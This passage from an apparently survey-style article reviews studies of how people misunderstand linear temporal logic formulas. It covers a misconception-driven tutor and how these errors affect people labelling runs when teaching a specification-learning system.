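*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added five more sets of answers. The first three groups in the table answered questions about finite traces, and the last two about infinite ones.

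| Participants | Wrong when judging traces | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course about LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from or near an LTLf research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

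The groups received different sets of questions, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows. In every group, judging traces produced the fewest errors of the three tasks.

Finite traces also cause mistakes. No finite trace with a red light satisfies G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because every red step requires another red step two steps later. Yet when asked what the formula means, seven people said in effect that the light blinks and that the trace needs at least three steps.

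People also find it hard to check formulas written by someone else. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete a task in a game of capture the flag. Average accuracy was 45%. Participants tended to call specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. The same tendency would be harmful in an equivalence query, where answering "yes" ends the learning.

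Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used the catalogue of mistakes to build an online tutor. The LTL Tutor creates wrong options by changing a correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the right answer is G(e → F h). One wrong option drops the G and another drops the F, so a wrong choice suggests what the user has misunderstood.

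The tutor keeps a score for each misconception, giving recent mistakes more weight, and uses these scores to choose later questions. After five wrong answers, it explains the most likely misconception and gives an example. Users can step through a trace to see which parts of the formula hold at each point. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. A missing "always" accounted for 29% of the mistakes. These figures show which mistakes people make, but not whether the tutor corrects their misconceptions.

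### When a misreading reaches the labels

Even the trace questions in these studies involved reading a formula. A teacher who answers a membership query compares the run with what they want, without reading a formula. Misconceptions about LTL can therefore mislead people who write, edit or approve a specification, but not those who only label runs.

The everyday word "until" shows where the exception lies. In their slides, Prasad and colleagues contrast two sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't say that the robot must leave the moment the battery is full. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor stops on arrival. The two possible formulas for the second sentence are

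on U dest

on U (¬on ∧ dest)

The first formula allows the motor to keep running at the destination, while the second requires a step at the destination with the motor off. A one-step trace with the robot at the destination and its motor on distinguishes them, because only the first formula accepts it.

If the teacher wants the motor to stop, they reject that run. This label is correct and leads the learner to the second formula, whatever the teacher believes about the operator U. The label is a mistake only if somebody else chose "on U dest" as the target and gave it to the teacher as an English sentence. This can happen in experiments, including the PICK study, whose participants judged runs against a written description. It can also happen at home when one person passes on another's instructions, or when the learner uses an ambiguous word in its question.

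Hints can also mislead the learner. A person who says "no bowl until the plate is down" may be happy with a run in which the robot places neither. The formula ¬Bowl U Plate rejects that run, so a learner that uses it to rule out candidate specifications may discard the correct one. To avoid this, the learner can first show the person the run with neither object and ask whether it is acceptable.

### Making runs easier to judge

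The simplest aid is to keep the whole run in view, as a list or a replay that the teacher can pause. In the illustration, this removes the error completely, but the evidence from psychology is less encouraging. The people who preferred 2, 5, 8, 4 were judging a record that they had been shown in full. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment, 96 people ranked film clips. Some knew about the ranking in advance and could evaluate the clips as they watched, while others ranked them from memory. Duration had only a small effect overall, and it was even smaller when people relied on memory. (The pleasant clips taken alone don't show that difference.)

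Rating an experience moment by moment doesn't seem to change its overall rating either. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that people gave film clips similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated them moment by moment. A learner that collects step-by-step judgments should therefore use them directly, and not expect them to correct the overall rating.

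The format also matters. In the second round of *Little Tricky Logic*, traces appeared as rows of letters, and thirteen answers showed confusion about the notation. Later rounds used pictures, but with different participants, so the change in error rates doesn't measure the benefit. Some students also used the operator "after" to join two events, as in English, although in the tool it meant "in the next state". Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", which they report seems to work better.

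A summary can make a long run short enough to remember. An agent may walk forty steps through an office when only two events matter, fetching coffee and delivering it. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) offers a possible basis for choosing what to include. It defines explanations by which observations must stay fixed to guarantee a formula's verdict, and which would have to change to reverse it. These definitions don't show that people would judge runs better with such a summary.

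The events a summary should include depend on the formula, which the learner doesn't yet know. The run "plate, other, bowl" satisfies the rule "plate at some point before the bowl", and the plate and the bowl are enough to explain why. The same run violates the rule "plate immediately before the bowl" because of the middle event. A summary that omits this event becomes "plate, bowl", which satisfies both rules, so the teacher's answer can no longer distinguish them. The learner should therefore keep every event that either candidate rule relies on.
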